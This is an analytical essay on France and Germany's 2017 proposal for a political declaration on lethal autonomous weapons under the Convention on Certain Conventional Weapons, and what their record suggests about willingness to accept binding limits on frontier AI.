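# What French and European diplomacy on autonomous weapons suggests about binding limits on frontier AI

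## What is being compared, and what would a binding limit require?

Once activated, lethal autonomous weapon systems select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether to restrict them, mostly in Geneva under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration there, which would have no legal force, while other states asked for a binding ban. In November 2026 the parties agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

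Governments face a related choice about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Can we infer from a government's conduct in one arms negotiation what it will accept in another field? France and Germany are good test cases because both have taken positions on autonomous weapons at dated meetings for about a decade, and both help decide how the European Union regulates AI. But a position taken in Geneva depends on the forum and the legal form under discussion as well as on the weapon. "Binding limit" can also mean anything from a duty to file a report to a promise not to build something.

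### The Convention and its consensus rule

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) restricts weapons only through separate protocols. Its main text contains general provisions, such as the rules for joining, amending and leaving. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may accept more later. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and only for states that consent. The CCW's parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, numbered 128 in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A treaty on autonomous weapons within this framework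 would be a sixth protocol.

Autonomous weapons came onto the CCW's agenda in 2013, when the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Angela Kane, who was the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs in 2013, described the early meetings in a 2018 article for the Carnegie Council. France chaired the first, over four days in May 2014, and a German ambassador chaired the next two, in April 2015 and April 2016. France and Germany had therefore chaired the meetings for three years before they made their own proposal. In 2014 few governments had a national policy on autonomous weapons. By 2016, 14 states wanted a pre-emptive ban, while the United States, echoed by Israel, argued that more autonomy could make weapons more precise and spare civilians.

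The 2016 meeting recommended a more formal body. That December, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, one of the reviews that the parties hold about every five years, created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS). Any party may take part. The Group's first planned session in 2017 was cancelled because states had not paid their dues. It first met that November, when France and Germany submitted their paper.

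The Group cannot make law and reports to the parties, who decide what happens next. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces the Group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, which was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let governments work on substance while they still disagreed about whether the result would be binding. The Group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to the machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

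It adopted that report by consensus, which in practice means that no state objected. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority. In October 2026, according to the Turkish outlet Anews, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument. But the First Committee cannot bind states, and in the CCW a single objection can stop a negotiating mandate. Kane thought this power to block was clearly important to the governments that chose to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW.

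The consensus rule has a firmer legal basis for the Group than for the Convention itself. In the *Final report* of their annual meeting (United Nations, 2017), the parties instructed the Group to work and report by consensus, and the later mandate repeats the instruction (United Nations, 2025). Under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of parties can have a conference convened to negotiate a new protocol, and that conference must adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". The blog Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out that the article does not use the word "consensus" here. Delegates adopted the Convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, cites a 1995 opinion by the UN's legal office that this episode set no rule and that a conference may choose another procedure.

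Campaigners have taken up the Article 8 route. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the necessary majority at 65 parties and counts 66 that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. But being ready to negotiate does not commit a state to bypassing the consensus rule, and states would argue over voting again once the conference had to adopt something.

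An objecting state can disrupt the meetings as well as refuse a final text. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation, and the parties ended up meeting informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings in November 2026, according to The News International. A few states can also weaken a text in exchange for letting it pass. At the United Nations preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the Group's report at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

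None of these objectors needed a veto to stay free of a new protocol, since a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The consensus rule also lets them stop other states from adopting one in that forum. This makes the diplomatic record harder to interpret. A government may propose a declaration because it does not want a treaty, or because it expects another state to block one. A government can also call for a treaty with little risk if it is confident that Russia or the United States will block it.

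### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

States argued for years about how to define autonomous weapons. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition among the main disagreements in October 2025. Two months later, the draft in *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. Two clarifications widened the description to include systems whose target parameters a human set beforehand and systems used only to destroy objects, not to kill.

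The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the 1990s, clearly fits. Its operators launch it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives onto the source. Nobody approves the individual strike. A remotely piloted drone does not fit if a human operator watches the video feed, picks the target and fires. The drone may be more sophisticated than the Harpy and may fly itself between waypoints, but a person makes the decisions about force.

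In systems between these two, a person gives the machine a target that it then has to find. On 4 September 2026 the Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained which of these systems the characterization covers, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. A weapon can fall outside it if military personnel have picked out the particular enemy formation to be attacked. It falls inside if they name only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that class to strike. He added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for.

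This test does not mention artificial intelligence. The Harpy meets it using a receiver and a library of radar signals, while a machine-learning system that only advises a human gunner falls outside the definition, however advanced it is. The Geneva talks concern the delegation of a decision to a machine, so their record is only partly about AI.

### What separates a declaration from a treaty

A political declaration and a treaty can contain the same words but differ in legal form. In a declaration, governments state what they intend to do. This creates no obligation under international law, and a minister can endorse the declaration at a conference without parliamentary approval. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Signature alone usually commits a state only not to undermine the treaty's purpose before it decides whether to ratify. Ratification also involves domestic institutions.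 In Germany, the Bundestag must pass a law consenting to treaties that touch federal legislation or the country's political relations. In France, parliament must authorise the ratification of treaties that, among other things, change statute law or commit public money.

The Group's last session gave one example of how much governments care about a text's legal form. Parts of the agreed text use the word "must". Türkiye accepted the text but said, according to the same United Nations transcript, that "must" only restated obligations each state already had, that the document created no new ones, and that the work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons in any case, so a state that rejects a new protocol still has to distinguish civilians from combatants when it uses these weapons.

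A treaty changes compliance less than one might expect. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties have a legal right to demand that it stop and make amends, while a state that ignores a declaration risks only its reputation. But a legal claim needs evidence, and many treaties provide few means of collecting it. The 1980 text of the CCW does not provide for inspections. The parties have since asked for national compliance reports, but the United Nations report for 2017 lists fewer than sixty states that filed one, including France and Germany.

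Leaving a treaty takes time, and others can see it happen. Under Article 9 of the United Nations convention, a party must give a year's notice to withdraw from the treaty or a protocol. If it is at war when the year ends, its obligations continue until the conflict is over. A government can abandon a declaration at any time without telling anyone. But a declaration does not have to rule out a later treaty. According to Digital Watch, the Group's chair noted in a 2021 summary that the options under discussion, including a treaty and a declaration, were not necessarily mutually exclusive.

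### Frontier AI and the ladder of commitments

Frontier AI is harder to define in law than an autonomous weapon, because the term describes a model's standing relative to other models. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years without having changed. A law or treaty would need a fixed proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training or a score on tests of dangerous abilities, and somebody would have to revise it as the technology advanced.

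A weapons protocol restrains a government's own armed forces, whereas a binding limit on frontier AI would mainly require a government to restrain private companies, because they build most frontier models. Many of these companies are in other countries.

European governments could make commitments ranging from very light to very heavy. Procedural duties govern how a company develops or releases a model, for example by requiring it to test the model first or report incidents. A capability limit forbids training or deploying models beyond a stated threshold.

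| Commitment | What the government accepts | Who can enforce it | How the government gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary statement | Aims or good practice, on paper | Nobody, though critics can quote the text | It stops acting on it |
| Procedural duty in domestic law, including EU law | Developers must test models, keep records or report incidents | Regulators and courts | Legislators amend the law |
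| Procedural duty by treaty | Similar duties, which it now owes to other states as well | Other parties, with whatever checks the treaty provides | Formal withdrawal, usually after notice |
| Capability limit by treaty | No training or deployment beyond a threshold | Other parties, who would need a way to detect violations | Formal withdrawal, usually after notice |
| Limit that binds Europe while others continue | European developers stop at a threshold that foreign rivals may pass | Regulators, or other parties, depending on the legal form | Repeal or withdrawal |

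"Accepting binding limits" means something different in each row. A voluntary statement is not binding, although governments sometimes present one as if it were. A procedural duty in domestic law does bind companies, but legislators can soften it when industry complains. France or Germany has less of this control over EU law, which no member state can rewrite alone. If the same duty moves into a treaty, developers may notice no difference, but the government gives up the freedom to change its mind alone. A refusal at that point would be better evidence of its attitude to international commitments than of its attitude to AI safety.

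The largest jump is from procedural rules to a capability limit. A company that must test a model can still release it, whereas a capability limit would rule out models above the limit, along with any revenue or military advantage they would have brought. Other parties would also want proof that nobody was training such a model in secret, so a government might have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

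The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would impose lighter requirements than this. Much of it consists of procedures: legal reviews, realistic testing, operator training and incident investigations. Its central prohibition covers weapons that no one could use without breaking humanitarian law, so their use is already illegal. A government could accept the whole draft as a binding protocol and give up few weapons that it could otherwise lawfully use. Support for such a protocol would therefore be fairly good evidence that a government would accept procedural duties for AI, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a capability limit.

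The table does not strictly rank the options by difficulty. A government might prefer a capability limit that the United States and China also accept to a burdensome procedural law that only Europe enforces. A limit on Europe alone is the hardest to win support for, and parties to the CCW largely avoid that problem. Under Article 7 of the convention, when one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the protocol still binds the states that have accepted it in their relations with each other. They owe the outsider nothing under it unless the outsider accepts and applies the same rules. An army can, at least in principle, observe a limit against one enemy and not another, whereas an AI developer that forgoes training a model has to do without it against every competitor.

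## What did France and Germany propose in 2017, and what came of it?

In working paper 4, submitted to the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts (13 to 17 November 2017), France and Germany considered a ban on autonomous weapons premature. They proposed a political declaration, a code of conduct, more openness about how states review new weapons, and a body of technical experts. States sent nine working papers to the meeting. Several dealt with what autonomous weapons are, including a Belgian paper on definitions and an American one on the weapons' characteristics, both listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

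Germany had already used these terms in October, when its statement to the First Committee called for discussion of policy guidelines and best practices for future weapons. Wareham (2018) quotes the statement in *Report on Activities*, her account of the meetings for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

### What the proposal contained

France and Germany wanted the CCW to produce the declaration in 2018, along with the code of conduct. The Group's summary in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes a statement of principles that would include human accountability and human control over the use of force, with some provision for transparency and technology review.

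How much this would have restricted armed forces depended on how lethal autonomous weapons were defined. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a report from the meeting, Acheson (2017) writes that France insisted that humans keep the final decision on lethal force, and Germany that they control decisions over life and death. But France also regarded lethal autonomous weapons as a future technology that would have no human supervision after activation. Under that definition, no weapon then in service qualified, not even the Harpy, so a declaration limited to such weapons would not have required any army to give up anything it already had. Egypt argued that the term could cover existing systems too.

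The code of conduct would have been "politically binding" but, like the declaration, would have had no legal force. A code normally describes behaviour, such as how to test a weapon or train the people who use it, while a declaration can state principles alone.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already obliged states to review new weapons. A state that develops or acquires one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review and need not publish the result, so other governments have little way of knowing how strict it was. The French strategy report AI for Humanity describes France's proposal as a way to improve transparency and confidence in these reviews. Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland supported the same approach in Geneva, and the Dutch suggested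 a guide to best practice.

The body of technical experts would have been part of the CCW. Cuba and Brazil disliked it because its membership would be limited, while any party can take part in the Group.

The two governments may have intended the declaration as a stage on the way to a treaty. Calling a treaty "premature" left room for one later. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), calls the declaration a first step. In March 2019, Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, spoke similarly of wanting to codify human control over all deadly weapons internationally and so take "a big step toward a global ban", according to Cyprus Mail's *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says* (2019).

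But agreeing to a first step would not have committed any state to go further. Acheson's account of the 2017 debate mentions no date or condition on which France and Germany would have been ready to open treaty negotiations. Frank Sauer, a German specialist who attended the talks with a group of academics campaigning for robot arms control, warned in the ECFR article that some states would stop the process after the first step.

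### Opposition from both sides

A declaration would have required less of governments than a treaty, but in the CCW it was subject to the same consensus rule, and it had opponents on both sides. The United States said it could support neither a politically binding nor a legally binding agreement at that time. Wareham lists Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom among the states that strongly opposed even discussing politically binding measures.

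The United States objected to the content as well as the form. According to Acheson, it held that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, so no minimum level of control should apply to all of them. It preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves each military to decide what is appropriate. A declaration on human control that the United States could accept would therefore have had to be vague on its central point. Britain thought it too early to ban the weapons without a definition, and Israel thought it too early even to define them. Acheson called this a catch-22, since a state that blocks the definition can also postpone the ban.

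On the other side, Algeria could not envisage voluntary measures without a treaty. It wanted a protocol banning the weapons first and other mechanisms afterwards. Cuba asked for the Group's report to state that there was no consensus on a declaration, a code of conduct or an expert body. Zambia had reservations about the declaration's substance and did not want a process that reached no conclusion. The Nobel Women's Initiative, a campaigning organisation, feared that a code of conduct would legitimise research towards fully autonomous weapons by implying that they may be developed if it is done responsibly.

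Brazil wanted a treaty but did not entirely reject a declaration, if it could help secure a definition and a commitment that humanitarian law applies. Switzerland supported the idea in principle. It thought a declaration was achievable and could build momentum, and suggested that the text might describe the weapons' characteristics and commit states to a certain level of human control. Italy thought the proposal deserved consideration. Wareham also lists the EU, Belgium and Spain as supporters.

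Some of the support did little to answer Sauer's worry, because a government could evidently like the declaration and be in no hurry to adopt it. On the Wednesday of the meeting, Japan called the Franco-German paper "persuasive and valuable". Wareham nevertheless lists Japan among the states that still opposed any action at that stage in Thursday's debate on what to do next.

Meanwhile the number of states asking for a ban grew slowly. Wareham counted 22 at the end of the 2017 meeting, after Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti brought the total to 26 in April 2018, according to *Crunch Time* (2018), a survey by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Austria was the only EU member among the 26. By September 2019 the total was 29.

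These totals are a less reliable measure of the balance in the CCW than they seem. Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe are on Wareham's list, but the 2018 United Nations report shows that none was a party to the convention, so none could have adopted a protocol there. China is hard to classify. In November 2017, Acheson listed it as supporting a ban, while Wareham recorded it that same week as opposed to any action for the time being.

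The totals also leave out states that wanted binding law but not necessarily a ban. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, called for negotiations on new international law. Acheson judged that most states already saw a binding instrument as the best option, and at least 20 of these wanted it to be a prohibition. France and Germany were therefore proposing a compromise when most states wanted something stronger and several major military powers wanted no new measures.

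### The Austrian, Brazilian and Chilean alternative

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would ensure human control over the weapons' "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. All three already supported a ban, but they asked for a broader instrument because one built around human control could prohibit some weapons and regulate others.

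Both proposals started from the principle of human control but differed over what governments should do about it. A declaration would have stated the principle and left each government to apply it. The mandate would have turned the Group's discussions into negotiations over a draft treaty, though it would not have determined how strict the treaty would be. The states that opposed a declaration could also block the mandate.

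The Group's 2018 report listed both proposals without choosing between them, along with two less ambitious positions. Some states wanted to keep discussing how humans and machines interact and to collect good practices for applying existing law, including weapons reviews. The other position was that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that no further legal measures were needed.

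Finland, Israel, Sweden, Britain and the United States argued in 2017 that national reviews were the best way to deal with autonomous weapons. The argument has some force, since a competent review before an army buys a machine should show whether the machine can tell civilians from combatants.

Critics doubted that reviewers could do this for software that changes. Mines Action Canada asked how they would find bias in a system's training data, and how they could vouch for a system that kept learning after the review. Switzerland, which favoured reviews, pointed out that an autonomous weapon may be connected to a network of older systems, some of which nobody has reviewed because they are not weapons themselves. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a review of 2017 by Davis and Verbruggen for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that most states valued the reviews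 but did not agree that they were enough.

More openness about reviews, as France and Germany proposed, would have helped with part of this. Other governments could have compared methods and noticed a careless review, though they could not have overruled it.

### From ten principles to a ministers' declaration

In August 2018 the Group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" instead of a declaration or a negotiating mandate. It affirmed them without prejudging the outcome of future discussions, so a state could accept them and still oppose both proposals.

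Two of the principles are close to the Franco-German plan. Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. States must also determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, as they are already obliged to do. Other principles cover safeguards against hacking and terrorist acquisition, and risk assessment during design and testing. Under another, states should consider how the technology might help them comply with humanitarian law, which fits the American argument that autonomy could spare civilians. The principles also protect peaceful uses of autonomous technology and discourage policymakers from treating the machines like people.

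It is hard to tell how much of this was due to France and Germany. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the Group had already agreed in November 2017 that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them. Those principles would probably have appeared in some document even if nobody had proposed a declaration.

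The 2019 talks started from the ten principles, according to SIPRI, and governments and other participants submitted half as many papers as the year before. PAX's *Convergence* (2019) reports that the Group added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction. This interaction should ensure that the use of the weapons complies with international law, but the principle sets no minimum level of human control. The CCW's parties adopted all eleven principles in November 2019.

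France and Germany did get a declaration in 2019, outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019) reports that foreign ministers from the two countries and dozens of others endorsed it at the United Nations on 26 September. They acted through the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal coalition that France and Germany had launched that year. The declaration did not need the consent of the United States or Russia.

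In the Alliance for Multilateralism's declaration, *Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the ministers encouraged states to apply the eleven principles worldwide and to expand them. They also called for the "clarification and development" of a "normative and operational framework" in the CCW. Such a framework could be a treaty, a code of conduct or a collection of good practice. Even so, the chair's draft report for the Group that year kept "development" in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed. A state that accepts only clarification can maintain that the existing rules are enough, because it is the word "development" that suggests something is missing from them.

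Campaigners were unimpressed. Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the rule on weapons reviews, objected in a policy note that France and Germany had taken principles the Group had already agreed and reframed them as "a political declaration" (Article 36, 2019). The objection is fair about the principles. In 2017 the two governments had wanted a new commitment from the CCW as a whole, but two years later they had a list from the Group, endorsed by the governments that were willing. Wareham, speaking for Human Rights Watch, called the declaration another step towards an inevitable treaty and urged the ministers to open negotiations.

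### What survived

| Part of the 2017 proposal | In the eleven principles | What else came of it |
|---|---|---|
| A political declaration by the CCW | The parties adopted principles, without that title | Willing governments endorsed the principles in a separate declaration |
| Human control over the use of force | Human responsibility, accountability and a human chain of command | France and Germany returned to the subject in later papers |
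| A code of conduct | Nothing | The CCW has not adopted one |
| Weapons reviews | A duty to check legality, in line with existing law | Reviews remain a national matter |
| Transparency about reviews | Nothing | It stayed on the Group's list of possible measures in 2018 |
| A body of technical experts | Nothing | France and Germany proposed it again in 2021 |

The principles left out the parts of the proposal that would have required governments to do something new. States would have had to draft a code of conduct, show each other how their reviews worked, and appoint experts. The principles on responsibility and legality mostly repeated what states already accepted. France and Germany had given up legal force at the outset, but they still did not get agreement on the rest of their proposal.

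The most important loss was human control, although some of it remained. In 2017 France had wanted a human to take the final decision. The principles allow a weapon to choose its own target, if the attack is otherwise lawful, with a commander who did not decide to strike being responsible for the result within a proper chain of command.

Because the principles were so general, governments could later read stronger requirements into them. In its guidance on putting the principles into practice, France (2021) interpreted the one on human-machine interaction as requiring "sufficient human control" over partially autonomous weapons throughout their life, with humans making the critical decisions on the use of force. It also argued that fully autonomous weapons would be contrary to the principles. France's interpretation bound no other country, but it was based on a text that every party had accepted.

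Supporters of a treaty used the principles in much the same way. Bolton, Byrne and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the Threat of Autonomous Weapons*, pointed out that the principles the Alliance had endorsed were voluntary and called for a legally binding instrument, with the Alliance's members in the lead. That August, France and Germany returned with a longer text, *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), which revived the expert committee and cited the paper of November 2017. A year later they joined Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a joint paper (2022) that built on the eleven principles and set out the two-tier approach.

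## Why did they prefer a declaration to a treaty?

In 2018 France told the Group that a binding instrument was neither realistic nor desirable, in PAX's paraphrase. A government that wanted a treaty could still call it unrealistic if it expected other states to block it. But calling it undesirable implied that France would not have wanted a treaty even if every other state had agreed. A state could propose a declaration for either reason, so we need other evidence to tell why France did.

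The French government also had to explain its position at home. In the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a deputy noted in a question that President Emmanuel Macron was "categorically opposed" to killer robots while France had supported only a declaration. The government answered that opening talks on a ban immediately would not be the right response, arguing that there was no international definition of such weapons and that current technology did not point to their arrival. Elsewhere in the records, it defended the declaration as part of a gradual approach that could produce a universal framework, and counted the ten principles of August 2018 among the first results.

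Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, saw the same declaration as a step toward a binding ban. France had not yet shown itself open to binding law, according to *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 study by Dahlmann and Dickow for the German foreign policy institute SWP.

### Legal form and depth

Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) gives four reasons why governments choose informal agreements. They may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, skip ratification, keep the option of changing the terms, or reach agreement quickly. Speed fits the Franco-German plan, which aimed for a declaration within a year. The wish to avoid visibility does not fit, because a declaration by all the CCW's parties would have been about as public as a treaty.

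Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treated "hard" and "soft" law as the two ends of a scale. An agreement is harder if it legally binds states, is precisely worded, and gives a court or other body authority to interpret and apply it. Hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences. But it takes longer to negotiate and takes away some of a government's freedom to act, a loss that is difficult to estimate when nobody knows how a technology will develop. A softer agreement lets governments learn about the problem before they commit, and can help states with different aims to compromise.

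George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that many treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states comply with most of their treaties, even without much enforcement. They defined an agreement's "depth" as the size of the change it requires. A deep agreement gives states more reason to cheat, so it needs more enforcement. A good compliance record may only show that governments chose shallow agreements.

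An agreement's legal form does not determine how much it requires of states. The CCW's first protocol is a binding treaty, but it required little. It forbids weapons whose main effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and armies had little use for such weapons. In autumn 1991, by contrast, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev publicly promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. They signed no treaty, yet the two sides took thousands of warheads out of service. Because the promises were informal, however, the United States had no right to inspect and could not confirm how fully Russia kept its side.

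A government's preference for a declaration or a treaty therefore does not prove whether it is willing to restrain its armed forces.

### What each explanation would lead us to expect

There are at least five plausible reasons for the 2017 proposal, one of which applies only to Germany. A government could have had several of them at once, but each would lead it to behave differently in other situations.

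| Reason for preferring a declaration | What we should see if this reason mattered most |
|---|---|
| Unwillingness to be bound | The government opposes a treaty even when the text would cost it little and other powers would join |
| Building a bridge between supporters and opponents of a ban | It adjusts its proposal to objections from both sides and leaves a later treaty open |
| Uncertainty about the technology | It wants definitions settled first, and grows readier for binding rules as they become clearer |
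| Keeping allies and major powers in the talks | It stays in forums that they accept and gives up wording that they reject |
| Keeping a joint line with France (Germany only) | Germany asks for more when it speaks alone, while joint texts stay within what Paris accepts |

### France

France's opposition to a treaty is puzzling because its definition of autonomous weapons covered no weapon then in service. According to PAX, France thought such a weapon could override the rules a human had given it and write new ones. It saw no military use for weapons beyond human command. A treaty that banned only these weapons would have required France to change almost nothing. A government that rejects a treaty requiring so little appears to object to the legal obligation itself.

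But France could not be sure that other negotiators would keep to its definition. Austria suggested that the talks might cover any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, which would include the Harpy and some air defence systems. Dahlmann and Dickow note that a broad definition could lead to a ban on weapons already in service, which most CCW parties, including Germany, did not want. France would have entered treaty negotiations without knowing whether the result would restrict it a good deal or not at all. Under Abbott and Snidal's theory, we would expect a state in that situation to prefer soft law.

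France and Germany weakened this argument themselves when they told the Group in 2018 that states did not necessarily need an exact definition to identify the relevant principles. Acheson reports that Egypt used similar reasoning to support a treaty, because states had started work on banning blinding lasers without first defining them. Austria believed that a binding rule on human control could be flexible enough to cover later technology. The missing definition therefore did not rule out a treaty, but it made one riskier than a declaration, where a vague principle has few consequences. A vague prohibition in a treaty might turn out to cover weapons that a country's army had already bought.

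Campaigners also disagreed with France about timing. In November 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s’opposer au développement des robots tueurs* warned that fully autonomous weapons could appear within a few years. Austria wanted rules before the weapons reached the battlefield. The absence of the technology can justify waiting, since governments know less about what they would be giving up, or acting early, since no army depends on it yet. If uncertainty was France's main reason, its resistance should have weakened as the subject became clearer. By 2019 the Group still had no agreed definition, so that prediction had not been fairly tested.

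France also wanted to keep its options in military AI. It told deputies that AI already reduced the risk of collateral damage and supported faster and safer decisions, and it complained that some people wanted to reduce the discussion of military AI to autonomous weapons. In November 2017 it said that it could not consider deploying such weapons without proof that they could comply with humanitarian law, which set a condition for their use but did not rule it out. In a July 2020 report, which Theatrum Belli republished as *Les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2020), French deputies similarly considered the debate on autonomous weapons legitimate but did not want it to interfere with defence AI in general.

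France called its proposal a middle way and said that delegations needed time to form their positions. But it also told one side that its goal was undesirable, which a mediator has no need to do. France seemed in less of a hurry than in 2017 too, since it now said that states could adopt a declaration once their discussions had matured.

France and Germany may have wanted to keep the United States in the talks, but there is little sign that this determined the content of their proposal. Their joint statements in 2018 still asked for "sufficient human control" and a human decision on lethal force. They kept this wording, and the proposal itself, although the United States had already objected to both. They may still have thought that a softer proposal would make the United States less likely to leave.

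France's position on explosive weapons in towns and cities suggests that it was cautious about restricting its forces as well as about signing treaties. In November 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom used *EWIPA* (2019) to set out principles for a political declaration on these weapons. They wanted it to reaffirm existing humanitarian law, which they believed would "efficiently minimise" civilian harm if everyone respected it. Such a declaration would have added little to what the law already required of armies. If France had objected only to legal obligations, it should have been willing to promise more. The comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect, because explosive weapons are a different subject and armies use them all the time.

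The evidence up to 2019 suggests that France preferred a declaration mainly because it was unwilling to accept a treaty and, to a lesser extent, because of uncertainty about what a treaty would cover.

### Germany

Reluctance alone explains less of Germany's position, because its governing parties had promised to seek a ban. In their 2013 coalition agreement, they committed to work for an international ban on fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from humans. In November 2017, Germany nevertheless signed a paper that called a ban premature. In their next agreement, in 2018, the parties again said they wanted autonomous weapons without human control "proscribed around the world".

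In a 2018 ECFR article, Ulrike Franke attributed Germany's support for a declaration to competing interests. Many decision-makers still saw Germany as a "civilian power" that prefers diplomacy to force, and the public was uncomfortable with military topics. But the government also wanted Germany to lead in AI research and was still writing its national AI strategy. Franke thought it might be worried about limiting its options too early. It also wanted a common position with France, even more so since Donald Trump's election, and France was unwilling to support a full ban. Franke described Germany's position as "aimed at pleasing everyone".

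Campaigners put more of the blame on France's influence. In March 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots criticised Germany for following France's reluctant position. If this was what held Germany back, we would expect it to have asked for more when it spoke for itself. Maas did, when he described a binding ban as the long-term goal. But according to PAX's summary, the options that Germany put forward in its own name in Geneva in 2018 were largely those of the joint paper, with good practice on exports added, and did not include a treaty. French influence may still have mattered, since Germany could hardly have undercut its joint proposal at the same talks, but the promised ban was not yet a German negotiating aim.

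Parliament did not press the government very hard either. The full Bundestag did not take up autonomous weapons until the end of 2018, Dahlmann and Dickow report. The issue arose over the European Defence Fund, an EU programme that pays for military research and development. The Greens wanted the government to make every effort to get autonomous weapons back on the list of projects the fund could not support, but parliament rejected their proposal in January 2019. That March, EU negotiators nonetheless agreed to exclude weapons that strike people without meaningful human control. The government's majority could not use the deadlock in Geneva as an excuse for its vote, because neither Russia nor the United States could veto the fund's rules.

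The economic worry that Franke mentions was rather weakly supported. Technical experts on a panel at the 2017 meeting all thought a ban was unlikely to interfere with peaceful uses of AI, according to Davis and Verbruggen. Algeria observed that banning blinding lasers had not harmed the civilian laser industry. But governments can act on a worry that experts do not share, and France and Germany jointly asked that any measures not hamper scientific progress.

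There is better evidence that Germany was trying to mediate. *Diplomats vs. Robots* (Rubner 2020), a commentary on the German debate, describes Germany as a mediator between supporters and opponents of an enforceable ban. Acheson lists Germany, along with supporters of a ban such as Argentina and Egypt, among the delegations that wanted to act before resolving every complexity. She does not list France, but her list was not complete. Germany could also present the declaration to both camps as progress without contradicting itself, since it had not dismissed a treaty as undesirable.

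It is less clear how much Germany was prepared to give up. It told the Group that a weapon had to be able to learn and develop self-awareness to count as autonomous. No existing weapon could do this, so a ban based on the German definition would have restricted as little as one based on the French definition. According to Dahlmann and Dickow, people in the Bundeswehr tended to dislike the idea of soldiers losing control and doubted that combat robots would meet the army's needs. Germany was more open than France to binding law, but this does not show that it would have accepted stricter limits on weapons it wanted.

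### Does a declaration delay a treaty or prepare one?

Many shared Sauer's fear that some states would go no further than the first step. Franke wrote that states developing autonomous weapons could use the talks to gain time. Dahlmann and Dickow thought that a declaration could help but might also stop further negotiations. It would leave many important decisions with global effects to individual governments for the time being. They wanted political pressure to continue after any declaration. A critic in the German magazine Blätter faulted France and Germany for calling the CCW a suitable forum.

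The declaration's European supporters had different expectations of what would follow it. Bulgaria called it an "important interim step" towards more tangible results. Belgium thought it the most realistic option and did not rule out legal measures once the debate had matured. Finland supported a set of principles that would "remind us of our existing common commitments", with more transparency and sharing of good practice, which a state could support without expecting any further steps.

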